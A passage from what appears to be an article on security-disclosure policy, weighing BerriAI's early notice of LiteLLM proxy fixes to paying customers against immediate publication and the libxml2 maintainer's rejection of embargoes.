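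But immediate publication also leaves most people exposed, because attackers can read a patch faster than organisations can install it. A short head start for some users reduces the number of vulnerable proxies on the day of publication. The benefit shrinks as the delay grows, since more people learn the secret and unlicensed users wait longer. A fixed limit of about a week would be easier to justify than three weeks, and it would be close to the seven days' notice that LiteLLM already promises enterprise customers for major security updates.

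Some open-source maintainers reject secrecy for a different reason. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, links the rejection of embargoes by the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used XML library, to the many organisations that rely on such software without helping to sustain it. That argument applies less to LiteLLM because BerriAI has paying customers to cover the extra work.

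BerriAI announced on 12 November that the permanent registry was available. In October it had said it was considering how to include open-source users and invited comments. Until they are included, their best protection against undisclosed flaws is to block all outside access to the proxy, which would also have kept outsiders from exploiting the October flaw. They had another reason to do so on 23 November, when LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped harden the proxy and that fixes were coming.
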